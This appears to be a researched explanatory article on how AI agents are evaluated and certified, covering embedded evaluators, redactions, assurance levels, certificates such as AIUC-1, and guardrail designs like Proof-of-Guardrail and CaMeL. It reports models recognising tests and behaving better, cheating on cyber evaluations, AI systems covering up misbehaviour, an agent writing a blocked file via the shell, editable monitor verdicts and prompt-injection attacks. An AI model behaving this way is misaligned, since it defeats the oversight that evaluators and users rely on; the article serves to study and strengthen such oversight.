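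The first assessments at OpenAI cover models during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke them to do so, whether they have tried to during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. These claims are precise, and an outsider could never check them. A company that uses OpenAI's agents to answer its mail would still need someone else to test them for prompt injection.

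### The right to publish

An evaluator that finds a serious weakness but may not report it helps the developer and nobody else. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The talks with Anthropic have since become easier, one source told the agency. Anthropic now plans three tiers of access:

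| Tier | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

Evaluators in tiers 2 and 3 can publicly dispute a redaction as long as they don't reveal what it hides. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices, and its redactions must fall into narrow categories. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It needs approval to publish, so if no review appears, readers won't be able to tell whether it was suppressed or never completed. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this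 review.

METR published a proposal the day before Anthropic's announcement. According to Reuters, METR says developers should allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and it calls for openness about redactions and the limits of an evaluator's access. Openness about those limits may be the most useful to readers. If an evaluator reports finding no problem with an agent's approval step, readers need to know whether it saw the code, attacked the product or only talked to the team.

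Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, the company may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which is itself informative. But Apollo might have to leave an engineer's remark that nobody reads the alerts out of the published report if no document supports it.

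METR's recent work shows how redactions affect a reader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes its report of 5 November on the speed of Anthropic's AI research. METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic had provided over about 11 weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, although its own team had some disagreements. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Readers therefore have the conclusion of people who saw the data, but can't check the estimates for themselves. (Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says this project began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so it shouldn't count as the programme's first result.)

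A report without redactions can leave readers in much the same position. METR reviewed the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and noted that the report contained no specific redactions. However, the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had summarised but not published, such as internal test suites and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out. Anthropic had been more open in 2025, when METR wrote that the public version of a pilot risk report contained much of the evidence the company cited, although that report dealt with a different risk.

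METR states in its assessment of four companies that, except where noted, no further redacted information from any of them was important to its conclusions. Other evaluators could include a similar statement. It reveals none of the companies' confidential information, and readers learn from it that the reason for the verdict isn't in the redacted material.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader who can't see the evidence needs to know how much an audit's conclusion still depends on the developer's honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and look at the whole organisation. For the invented claim that an agent blocks 99% of prompt injections, the levels might work roughly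 like this:

- After an AAL-1 audit, a reader could conclude that the agent blocked 99% of the auditors' attacks, provided the company had told them the truth about the version and settings. Brundage and colleagues consider this level the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- An AAL-2 audit would involve more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. The auditors might compare the tested settings with those that customers use and check that staff respond to alerts. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
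- At AAL-3, few important facts would still rest on the company's word. The auditors might take the product directly from the company's servers instead of accepting a copy.
- At AAL-4, a reader could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about anything that mattered to the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. They want philanthropists, governments and companies to fund research that would make them feasible. Until then, every positive finding from an inside evaluation depends partly on the developer having shown the evaluators the real system.

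A report that finds a flaw requires much less trust in the developer than one that finds none. CAISI's attack worked on a product that OpenAI was selling, and OpenAI had no reason to invent a flaw in it. But a developer could get a clean result by giving evaluators a safer version than the one it sells. There is no evidence that any of the companies here did so, but an AAL-1 audit couldn't rule it out.

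METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than the access earlier evaluations had, but the level doesn't depend on access alone. Brundage and colleagues want audits across the industry to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms. Six people who choose a few questions can do excellent work without covering all of these areas.

The level also doesn't indicate how long a conclusion stays valid. Brundage and colleagues recommend listing the assumptions each finding depends on and having the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. If an auditor tested an email assistant with two input filters and the developer replaces one, the old result should stop counting until someone repeats the test.

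### Accenture and the dispute over independence

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consulting company Accenture would also provide embedded evaluators. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation. By comparison, METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

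Anthropic chose Accenture partly because the firm helps businesses and governments in many industries deploy AI and so understands how they use it. This knowledge is an advantage in checking agent safeguards, because evaluators who have seen a retailer switch off an approval step are more likely to test what happens without it.

The objection is that Accenture already does a great deal of business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a major expansion of their commercial partnership, including a new Accenture Anthropic Business Group and Claude training for about 30,000 Accenture staff. A harsh report on Claude's safeguards could therefore make it harder for Accenture to sell its own services. This could matter even if nobody at Faculty acted dishonestly, since a manager might simply choose a less awkward subject for the next investigation.

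On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports their minimum conditions as being that frontier AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment depends on its findings. Accenture fails the condition on other business, but nothing in the announcements suggests that it fails the other two.

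Anthropic also pays for Accenture's evaluation work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic justifies paying directly because the work is important and urgent, and no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists. That is a fair reason to start before a better system is ready, but it becomes less convincing every year the payments continue.

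By October, Anthropic had published requirements for its evaluators. According to Clubic, these include independence from the company, with no shares in it and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, so it might not strictly count as dependent, but the unit paid for the evaluations could easily be. Anthropic told Reuters that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Anthropic still has time to separate Accenture's evaluation work from its sales of Claude.

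METR has critics too. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. According to its *Featured Research* page, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens (credits for using them), which it uses for engineering as well as evaluations. This is a much weaker financial tie than Accenture's, but METR can't do its most important work without the developers' cooperation. Developers might be slower to grant access to an evaluator that has published a damaging report.

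That problem would remain even if governments paid for everything, because developers choose which evaluators get access. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and using standard contracts to make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also suggest a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, and a separate body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. These measures don't require proof that a particular evaluator is biased, which outsiders could rarely provide.

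### When the model recognises the test

An evaluator with perfect access and no conflicts of interest can still get the wrong answer if the model behaves differently during a test. Models often have plenty of clues that they may be being tested, including where they are running. In April 2026, UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI, described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

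A model's awareness of a test can change its results in ways unrelated to good behaviour. In July, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for when a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI tells readers to consider its clean alignment results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

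A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 5% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. The evaluator will measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true one. In general, the measured rate is *r*(1 − *q*), where *r* is the rate in real use and *q* is the share of tests the agent recognises.

Running more tests doesn't correct for an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test. After 3,000 runs without a failure, the 3/*n* formula gives an upper bound of 0.1%, but only on the failure rate under test. If the agent recognised 98% of the tests and behaved well in all of those, a true failure rate of 5% would fit the same result.

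A test can also overstate how often an agent would attack. An agent that decides it is in a simulation might attack more freely because no real person could come to harm. This could explain some of the attacks in the Astra simulation, in which case 29.2% would be too high an estimate for real work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

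Unlike an ordinary user, an evaluator who can read the model's raw reasoning can count the runs in which it mentions a test and compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest. If the agent breaks rules in 4% of the runs where it mentions no test and in none of the others, the average for all runs is too optimistic. This method misses a model that suspects a test without writing that down. Researchers at Goodfire plan to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, and such work might eventually detect suspicion that never appears in the text.

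Evaluators can also study real work instead of tests. Apollo's question about whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use is valuable because a model fixing a real bug for an engineer is less likely to treat the task as a test. Answering it requires complete records, since an agent that can edit its own logs could hide misbehaviour even from an evaluator who reads every line. In October, METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and recommended that developers protect the tools that record an agent's actions as carefully as any other critical security system.

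## What certificates for AI agents cover

A firm that sells a customer service agent built on someone else's model is more likely to answer a buyer's security questions with badges on its website than by letting outside evaluators work in its offices, which very few AI companies do. Three common badges are SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC-1, which dates from 2025, deals specifically with agents. All four involve some work by an outside assessor, but only AIUC-1 requires anyone to attack the agent.

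### SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

SOC 2 is technically a report, not a certificate. An independent accounting firm examines a service company's internal controls over areas such as security, availability and privacy, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The auditor might pick 25 former employees and check that the company closed their accounts on time, or pick 25 software changes and check that a second engineer approved each one. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

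The company gives the report to customers and serious prospects, usually under a confidentiality agreement. They can read the company's description of its system, the auditor's opinion and, in a Type 2 report, the tests and any failures the auditor found. The public sees only the badge, which doesn't show which product the audit covered or whether any control failed.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company has to identify its security risks, decide how to deal with them, assign responsibility and regularly check its own work. An auditor from a certification body checks this by reading the company's documents, interviewing staff and looking at records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits in between, and names the part of the organisation it covers. The company gets the detailed audit report. Customers usually get the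 certificate, though they can also ask for the list of controls the company has chosen to apply.

ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to AI. Schellman, an auditing firm that certifies companies against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, explains in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI policies, governance structures and management processes. ISO/IEC (2025) added a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with rules meant to make certifiers' work more competent, consistent and reliable. Even if these rules improve the audits, the audits will still be of management. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't target the behaviour of agents.

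| Badge | Subject | Assessor | Who sets the rules for assessors | Attacks on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | Accounting firm | AICPA | Not required |
| ISO 27001 | Information security management | Certification body | International standards and accreditation bodies | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management | Certification body | International standards and accreditation bodies | Not required |
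| AIUC-1 | A particular agent or group of agents | AIUC and an auditor | AIUC | Required every quarter |

### How a vendor can hold three badges and publish no test

A hypothetical company uses an agent to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. The SOC 2 auditor confirms that only authorised engineers can change the agent's code. The ISO 27001 auditor confirms that the company keeps a register of security risks, with someone responsible for each. The ISO/IEC 42001 auditor confirms that the company has assessed how its AI could harm people and has a policy for dealing with complaints. None of them tests the agent with an invoice containing a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details. All three may have done their jobs properly even if such an invoice works one time in ten.

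A SOC 2 audit can sometimes include evidence about an agent's behaviour. If the company requires prompt injection tests before every release, the auditor can treat this rule as a control and ask for the test records of several releases. The auditor would then confirm that the company ran the tests, but not that the agent did well in them, unless the rule also sets a pass mark. Even then, only customers who read the report would learn the result.

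The three badges are still worth having. A SOC 2 auditor looks for problems such as a former employee being able to log in and rewrite the agent's instructions, which would make the agent useless to a customer even if it resisted every injection. But a customer of HubSpot's Breeze, for example, might ask whether a stranger's email can hijack the agent and receive a SOC 2 report, which does not answer that question.

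### The allegations against Delve

Buyers also have to trust that the assessor did the work. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, citing an article in the magazine Inc., describes a whistleblower investigation into Delve, a startup that sells compliance services, which alleges that Delve generated fraudulent audit reports, fabricated evidence of controls and created an appearance of compliance for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of these claims, and the situation was still unfolding when the article appeared.

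Mondaq suspects that such conduct is not the norm, but says nobody can tell how widespread it is. It advises buyers to find out who performed the audit, whether the auditor had a conflict of interest, which services the audit covered and what has changed since, and to ask questions if dozens or hundreds of companies all report zero incidents. The audit's dates matter especially for agents, because many vendors have added an agent to an older product. If the auditor's observation period ended in March and the vendor launched its agent in June, the report can't cover the agent.

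### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched AIUC-1 as a kind of SOC 2 for AI agents. The standard covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. ElevenLabs' *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by a voice AI company that holds the certificate, reports 51 requirements, which is consistent with Zeltser's figure of more than 50 controls. The controls that apply to an agent depend on what it can do.

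Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC authorised, says the process typically takes four to eight weeks. It has roughly six steps:

1. The vendor and its assessors agree which agents the certificate will cover. Schellman says a company with several agents typically starts with the riskiest, such as those that act most independently or handle the most sensitive data.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, technical documents, safeguards and testing procedures with the standard. It then works with the vendor to fill any gaps, which may mean rewriting a policy or adding a technical safeguard.
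3. AIUC attacks the agent. It looks for problems including prompt injection, data leaks, unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and hallucinations. Schellman (2026) writes of thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.
4. An auditor gathers evidence and compares it with the requirements. According to Sensiba (2026), another auditing firm, this includes reviewing production code, configuration and logs.
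5. The auditor issues a report and sends it to AIUC, which Sensiba says then issues the certificate.
6. AIUC tests the agent again every quarter, and the full audit takes place once a year.

This is much better evidence about an agent than the other three badges provide, because someone other than the vendor attacks the product and an auditor can look at its production settings. At the lowest AI Assurance Level, by comparison, readers would have to rely on the company's word about the version and settings.

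However, the order of the steps can make the final result look too good. Sensiba says that the vendor fixes vulnerabilities found in the attack tests before certification. These fixes benefit customers. But suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed, the vendor blocks those 40 texts, and AIUC runs the same 1,000 attacks again. It could now find no successful attacks, even though a slight rewording of each blocked text would still work. AIUC could prevent this by writing new attacks for the second round, and a buyer should ask whether it did.

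Basing the scenarios on real incidents makes the test relevant, since criminals reuse attacks that have worked before. But it has a similar drawback, because past attacks are a poor guide to what an attacker who adapts can do, as Nasr and colleagues found. Buyers therefore also need to know whether AIUC tailors its attacks to the product.

A third question is what the pass mark is. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces one of the mandatory requirements, D004. The vendor must appoint outside experts at least every three months to test whether the agent's tool calls can take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond their intended scope. As worded, the requirement sets no maximum failure rate. Notes for the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, which had AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani as a guest, describe the attack tests as pass-or-fail. An agent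 that fails one attack in 10,000 and an agent that fails one in 50 could therefore hold the same certificate, depending on where AIUC sets the pass mark.

### What certified companies disclose

Vendors' announcements of their certificates contain few results. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to audit firms, announced in May that its agents had been certified under AIUC-1, in addition to its ISO 42001 certificate and SOC 2 Type 2 report. The announcement mentions thousands of adversarial scenarios but not how many succeeded.

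KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, gave slightly more detail about its own certified agent. CFO Dive reports that the agent, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests covering prompt injection, hallucinations, content safety and other issues. KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

This claim covers only major failures, so there may have been any number of minor ones. A buyer would need to know how the testers defined "major". If an injected instruction made the agent copy the wrong figure from a document, one tester might call that minor and another might not.

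The number of prompt injection tests is also missing. If they made up a fifth of the 900 tests, there were 180. Even if all 180 attacks were independent and failed, the 3/*n* formula would give an upper bound of about 1.7% on the true rate of successful attacks. KPMG's agent may be far safer than this, but the total of 900 tests isn't enough to show that.

Other holders report different totals. In CIO Influence, Dattani says that UiPath, which sells automation software, put its agents through more than 2,000 technical evaluations. UiPath had a suite of agents tested, and an agent with more abilities needs more tests. Many of the tests could also be variations on the same attack. For these reasons, the higher total doesn't necessarily make UiPath's certificate worth twice as much as KPMG's.

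Some descriptions of the certificates go well beyond this evidence. In Fieldguide's announcement, Dattani says auditors can now confidently certify that agents are "safe to deploy for enterprises, at scale." *What is AIUC-1*, by the consultancy CompliancePoint, more modestly describes the certificate as evidence that an organisation takes AI governance seriously and has implemented and tested risk controls. A buyer should prefer the second description, because no finite set of attacks can establish that an agent is safe for every company that might use it.

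The missing figures may well be in the audit report, which is 100 pages long, according to the podcast notes. A customer can ask the vendor for it, as with a SOC 2 report. But vendors could also publish, in two lines of a press release, the number of prompt injection attempts, how many succeeded, and the version and settings tested.

### Who chooses the scope and the auditor

Zeltser thinks an AIUC-1 report is useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, but he has several objections to the scheme. The first is that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor can choose what it submits for certification. The vendor can also choose which tools, data flows and uses to include.

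Suppose a vendor sells two versions of a customer service agent, one that only drafts replies for a person to send and one that can issue refunds. The vendor could have the first certified and put the badge on a web page that advertises both. Zeltser therefore tells buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the scope just says "the agent", he warns, the certificate usually won't cover what the buyer's organisation uses.

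Customers can also create the same mismatch. If AIUC had tested the retailer's complaints agent with approval on, the retailer that turned approval off would not be running the agent that AIUC tested. A certificate can cover the product as the vendor supplies it, and perhaps a few common configurations, but a customer who changes the permissions has to test the result.

Zeltser says that some controls in the areas of safety and effects on society depend on judgement, and that a vendor can satisfy them with documents alone. He recommends asking what testing took place in these two areas.

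His second objection is that the vendor chooses its auditor. Auditing firms want repeat business, and he says promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. By the time Sensiba received provisional accreditation, vendors could also choose Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton or Mastermind. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers an audit of operational controls.

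Shopping around for a lenient auditor would have a limited effect on the attack tests, because AIUC runs them whichever auditor the vendor picks. It could matter more for the rest of the audit. A lenient auditor might accept a written rule that staff review flagged outputs, while a stricter one would ask to see last month's reviews.

The quarterly retests reduce one weakness of the other badges, since a SOC 2 report can be many months old when a buyer reads it. But an AI product can still change significantly between retests. If AIUC tests an agent on 1 March and the vendor replaces the underlying model on 10 March, customers may use the new version until June before AIUC tests it with attacks. The certificate also reflects only the annual audit, so buyers have to ask separately for evidence from the latest retest.

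### AIUC's many roles

Zeltser considers AIUC's business model the most important problem. AIUC writes the standard, runs the attack tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step.

AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas ISO 42001 certifiers answer to separate accreditation bodies and the AICPA governs SOC 2. Sensiba received provisional accreditation, then carried out a "witness audit" of Cresta, an AI customer service company, while AIUC watched. This is a sensible way to check an auditor's competence, but an auditor who thinks AIUC's attacks are too easy would have to criticise the company that accredits it.

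The repair stage creates another conflict of interest. Schellman says it acts only as an independent assessor, not as a consultant. AIUC, however, helps vendors fix their gaps and then tests the result. If a filter that AIUC recommended later fails its tests, AIUC has to report a flaw in its own advice.

Zeltser compares AIUC to credit rating agencies, which earn their fees from the companies they rate. He says this arrangement helped inflate ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is fair in one respect, because a certifier that rejects too many vendors will lose business to a more lenient competitor if one appears.

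AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money when certified agents cause harm. Credit rating agencies, by contrast, had no comparable stake in the bonds they rated.

The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC pays. In an invented example, a vendor pays $15,000 for certification and buys insurance against a loss of $1 million. Its agent has a weakness that raises the yearly chance of such a loss from 1% to 3%. If AIUC bears the whole loss, overlooking the weakness costs it an expected $20,000 a year, which is more than the fee. If other insurers bear 90%, the expected cost to AIUC is only $2,000 a year, so the fee is the stronger incentive.

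According to the podcast notes, the insurance comes through Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where underwriters take on risks. If these underwriters bear most of the losses, AIUC has less reason to be strict, but the underwriters have more reason to examine its tests. AIUC could strengthen its reply considerably by publishing how the losses are divided.

The argument also applies only to agents that AIUC insures. ElevenLabs describes itself as the first voice AI company to get the certification "with AI Insurance", which suggests that a vendor can be certified without being insured. An insurer can also accept a weak agent and charge a higher premium, which doesn't reduce the risk. And some harms never lead to a claim, for instance when an agent leaves an important email out of a summary and nobody notices.

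Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement. Before 2008, the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and badly underestimated the risk. AIUC may want to find every serious flaw and still miss some, because the methods for testing agents are new.

Large customers provide another check on AIUC, since they have good reason to want a demanding standard for the agents they buy. In February, Schellman said that the AIUC-1 Consortium, which helps shape the standard, included more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies. KPMG later put the membership at more than 250 leaders from Fortune 1000 companies. Vendors also take part. KPMG announced that it would join the consortium when it received its certificate, and ElevenLabs is a technical contributor. Excluding vendors would be a mistake because they understand the technology, but they also have an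 interest in requirements that their own products already meet.

Insurance claims could eventually provide better evidence than any of these arguments. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommends classifying AI incidents by the source of the failure, the harm, the configuration in use and the control that prevented or limited the loss. If AIUC published its own claims in this form, along with the number of agents it insures, outsiders could see how often certified agents cause losses. Comparing them with uncertified agents would still be difficult, because vendors that seek certification are probably more careful to begin with.

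### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering, which *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. The two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

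Combining AIUC's attacks with a SOC 2 audit makes sense because each covers something the other lacks. The attacks may show that an email filter works on the day of the test. The SOC 2 auditor can check whether the vendor controls who may change that filter and records each change. With both, a buyer can better judge whether the filter in use today is the one AIUC attacked.

"Comprehensive" is still a strong claim, because two good audits can leave out the same thing, such as a tool that the customer connects after buying the product. Whether "independent" is accurate depends on AIUC's role. The involvement of the AICPA, a long-established professional body, may partly answer the complaint that AIUC-1 has no authority beyond AIUC's own. It would not remove the conflicts of interest that Zeltser describes if AIUC keeps running the tests and selling the insurance.

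The AICPA is also revising SOC 2, with the stated aim of making the reports more relevant, usable and valuable. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reports that the public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. It would be particularly useful to buyers of agents if the revision required any vendor whose system includes an agent to describe how it tests the agent and report the results to the auditor. SOC 2 reports would then contain evidence about the agent's behaviour even when the vendor chooses not to pay for AIUC-1.

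## Technical proof that a safeguard ran or must hold

A certificate records what an assessor found, but the vendor may change a filter a week later. Cryptography can provide fresher evidence, because a computer can sign a record of the code it ran to produce a particular answer. Developers can also design an agent so that some attacks fail whatever the model does. Either kind of proof can be much stronger than a test score, but it covers only one precise statement, usually narrower than the claim a buyer cares about.

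### Proof-of-Guardrail

Suppose a developer runs a financial advice bot on Telegram and says that an open-source guardrail checks every answer. Users can't see the developer's server, so they can't tell whether the guardrail is on. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way for the developer to prove it while keeping the bot's own design private. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. It works like this:

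1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public program, the wrapper, which handles all of the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers.
2. The protected area loads the wrapper and computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the program. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The developer loads the private agent. The measurement doesn't cover it, so it can stay secret.
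4. A user sends a question, the agent drafts an answer, and the guardrail checks it.
5. The wrapper computes a hash of the question and answer together. The hardware then signs a document, the attestation, that contains this hash and the measurement.
6. The user checks that the signature is genuine, that the measurement matches the public code, and that the other hash matches the conversation on the screen.

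To test the system, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the answer in another 100. The user's checks caught every change.

Guardrail checks and answers took 25% to 38% longer on the protected server than on an ordinary one. On one set of questions, the average time to generate an answer rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Producing the attestation added a tenth of a second. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the whole guardrail program has to fit in the protected memory. For a server that runs continuously, the difference is only about $130 a month. Neither price includes the fees for the AI model, which the agent used through an outside service.

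### A guardrail that ran and still failed

The attestation shows that the guardrail checked the answer, but the guardrail may have misjudged it. Jin and colleagues tested two guardrails. One of them, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. A user could therefore receive a valid attestation for a dangerous answer. The two guardrails looked for unsafe content and factual errors, so the experiments don't show how well an attested guardrail would stop prompt injection.

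Because the guardrail's code has to be public, a dishonest developer can practise against it in private until a harmful answer gets through. If each rewording of the answer had an independent 46% chance of passing Llama Guard, at least one of three would pass about 84% of the time. Jin and colleagues give the example of a developer who finds a way to trick the guardrail, so that a financial news agent can present misleading advice alongside a genuine proof that the guardrail ran.

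The private agent might also interfere with the wrapper from inside. If it can run commands in the protected area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text that can't execute, such as prompts. This would prevent the bypass but exclude developers who want to keep some of their code secret.

Users also need to know exactly what the hardware signed. In the Telegram demonstration, the attestation covered the answer but not the question. A dishonest developer could ask its own bot about a government savings account, get the attested answer "Yes, that is a low-risk investment", and show it to someone who had asked about a new cryptocurrency. The full design prevents this by including the question in the hash.

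The proof still depends on other companies. Users have to trust Amazon, which supplied the protected hardware, to measure the code correctly and keep the signing keys safe. In the experiments, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through an outside service, OpenRouter. The attestation covers the code that requested and applied Llama Guard's verdict, but users also have to trust that OpenRouter ran the real model.

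Even so, the method would catch a developer that had switched the guardrail off or misconfigured it by accident, which users could not otherwise detect. Jin and colleagues also mention earlier work on "attestable audits", which let users confirm that the model they are talking to has passed a particular audit. This would help with a weakness of inside evaluations, which is that a developer could give evaluators a safer model than the one it sells.

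### Anderson's three criteria

An attestation is more useful when readers can tell from the public code what the safeguard will do. James P. Anderson set out a test for this in a 1972 computer security report for the US Air Force. A mechanism that controls access should check every relevant action, be protected from tampering by the program it controls, and be small and simple enough for someone to show that it is correct. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies these criteria to AI agents.

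Suppose a customer service agent may not refund more than $50 without a person's approval. A developer could write this rule into the agent's prompt, ask a separate model to judge each refund, or put a check in the ordinary code that issues refunds.

| Safeguard | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | No, the model may ignore it | No, a hostile email can override it | No |
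| Model-based guardrail | Yes, if ordinary code calls it for every refund | Doubtful, because it reads text that an attacker may control | No, although the code around it may be |
| Permission check in code | Yes, if every refund goes through it | Yes, if the agent can't edit it | Usually |

Li and colleagues conclude that prompt instructions meet none of the criteria. Such instructions can still make bad behaviour rarer. In one experiment, Claude Code's model could have used a shell command to reach an internal server, but it didn't try in any of five runs. The researchers attribute this to the model's choice of action, so a customer has no guarantee that it will act the same way next time.

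They also tested the model-based monitors in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI. When the monitor's model crashed, timed out or returned nonsense, both products correctly blocked the action. But Codex CLI's monitor reads the agent's justification for the action, and the product stores the verdict in a file that the agent can edit. Li and colleagues didn't try to trick either monitor into approving something harmful, but the adaptive attacks on detectors described earlier suggest what might happen if someone did.

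A permission check in code can meet all three criteria and still fail if the agent has another way to take the blocked action. The file tool in Google's Gemini CLI blocked writes outside the user's project folder, even in the most permissive of three modes. With a real model in control, the agent used the shell to write the file anyway in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had rejected the write. A sandbox around the whole process avoids this problem because it also covers the shell.

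The rule itself may also be too weak. An attacker who can't get a $1,000 refund might get 21 refunds of $49, and a code check that looks at each refund separately would allow them all. If the rule is written in ordinary code, a reviewer can see this gap by reading it, without guessing which attacks to try.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses ordinary code to limit the effects of prompt injection. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a short program for an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting at 3pm.

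One model receives the user's request but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, and send the message to that address. A second model, which has no tools, reads the channel and extracts the address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

Suppose someone has posted a hidden instruction in the channel to forward the company's files to an outside address. The instruction may mislead the model that reads the post, but that model can't forward anything. The model that wrote the program never receives the post, and the program has no step for forwarding files. This protection doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack.

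*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee more formally. The agent can follow only a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information. A hostile message may influence which branch of the plan the agent takes, for example at an "if" statement, but it can't add a branch.

The attacker can still try to change the data inside a permitted step, for instance by making the extraction return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against the developer's policies before every tool call. A policy that forbids messages to any address from an untrusted source would also block the user's legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same source. Another developer might allow the message or ask the user to confirm the address.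 Two products that both use CaMeL could therefore protect their users differently, so an outsider has to know the policies as well as the design.

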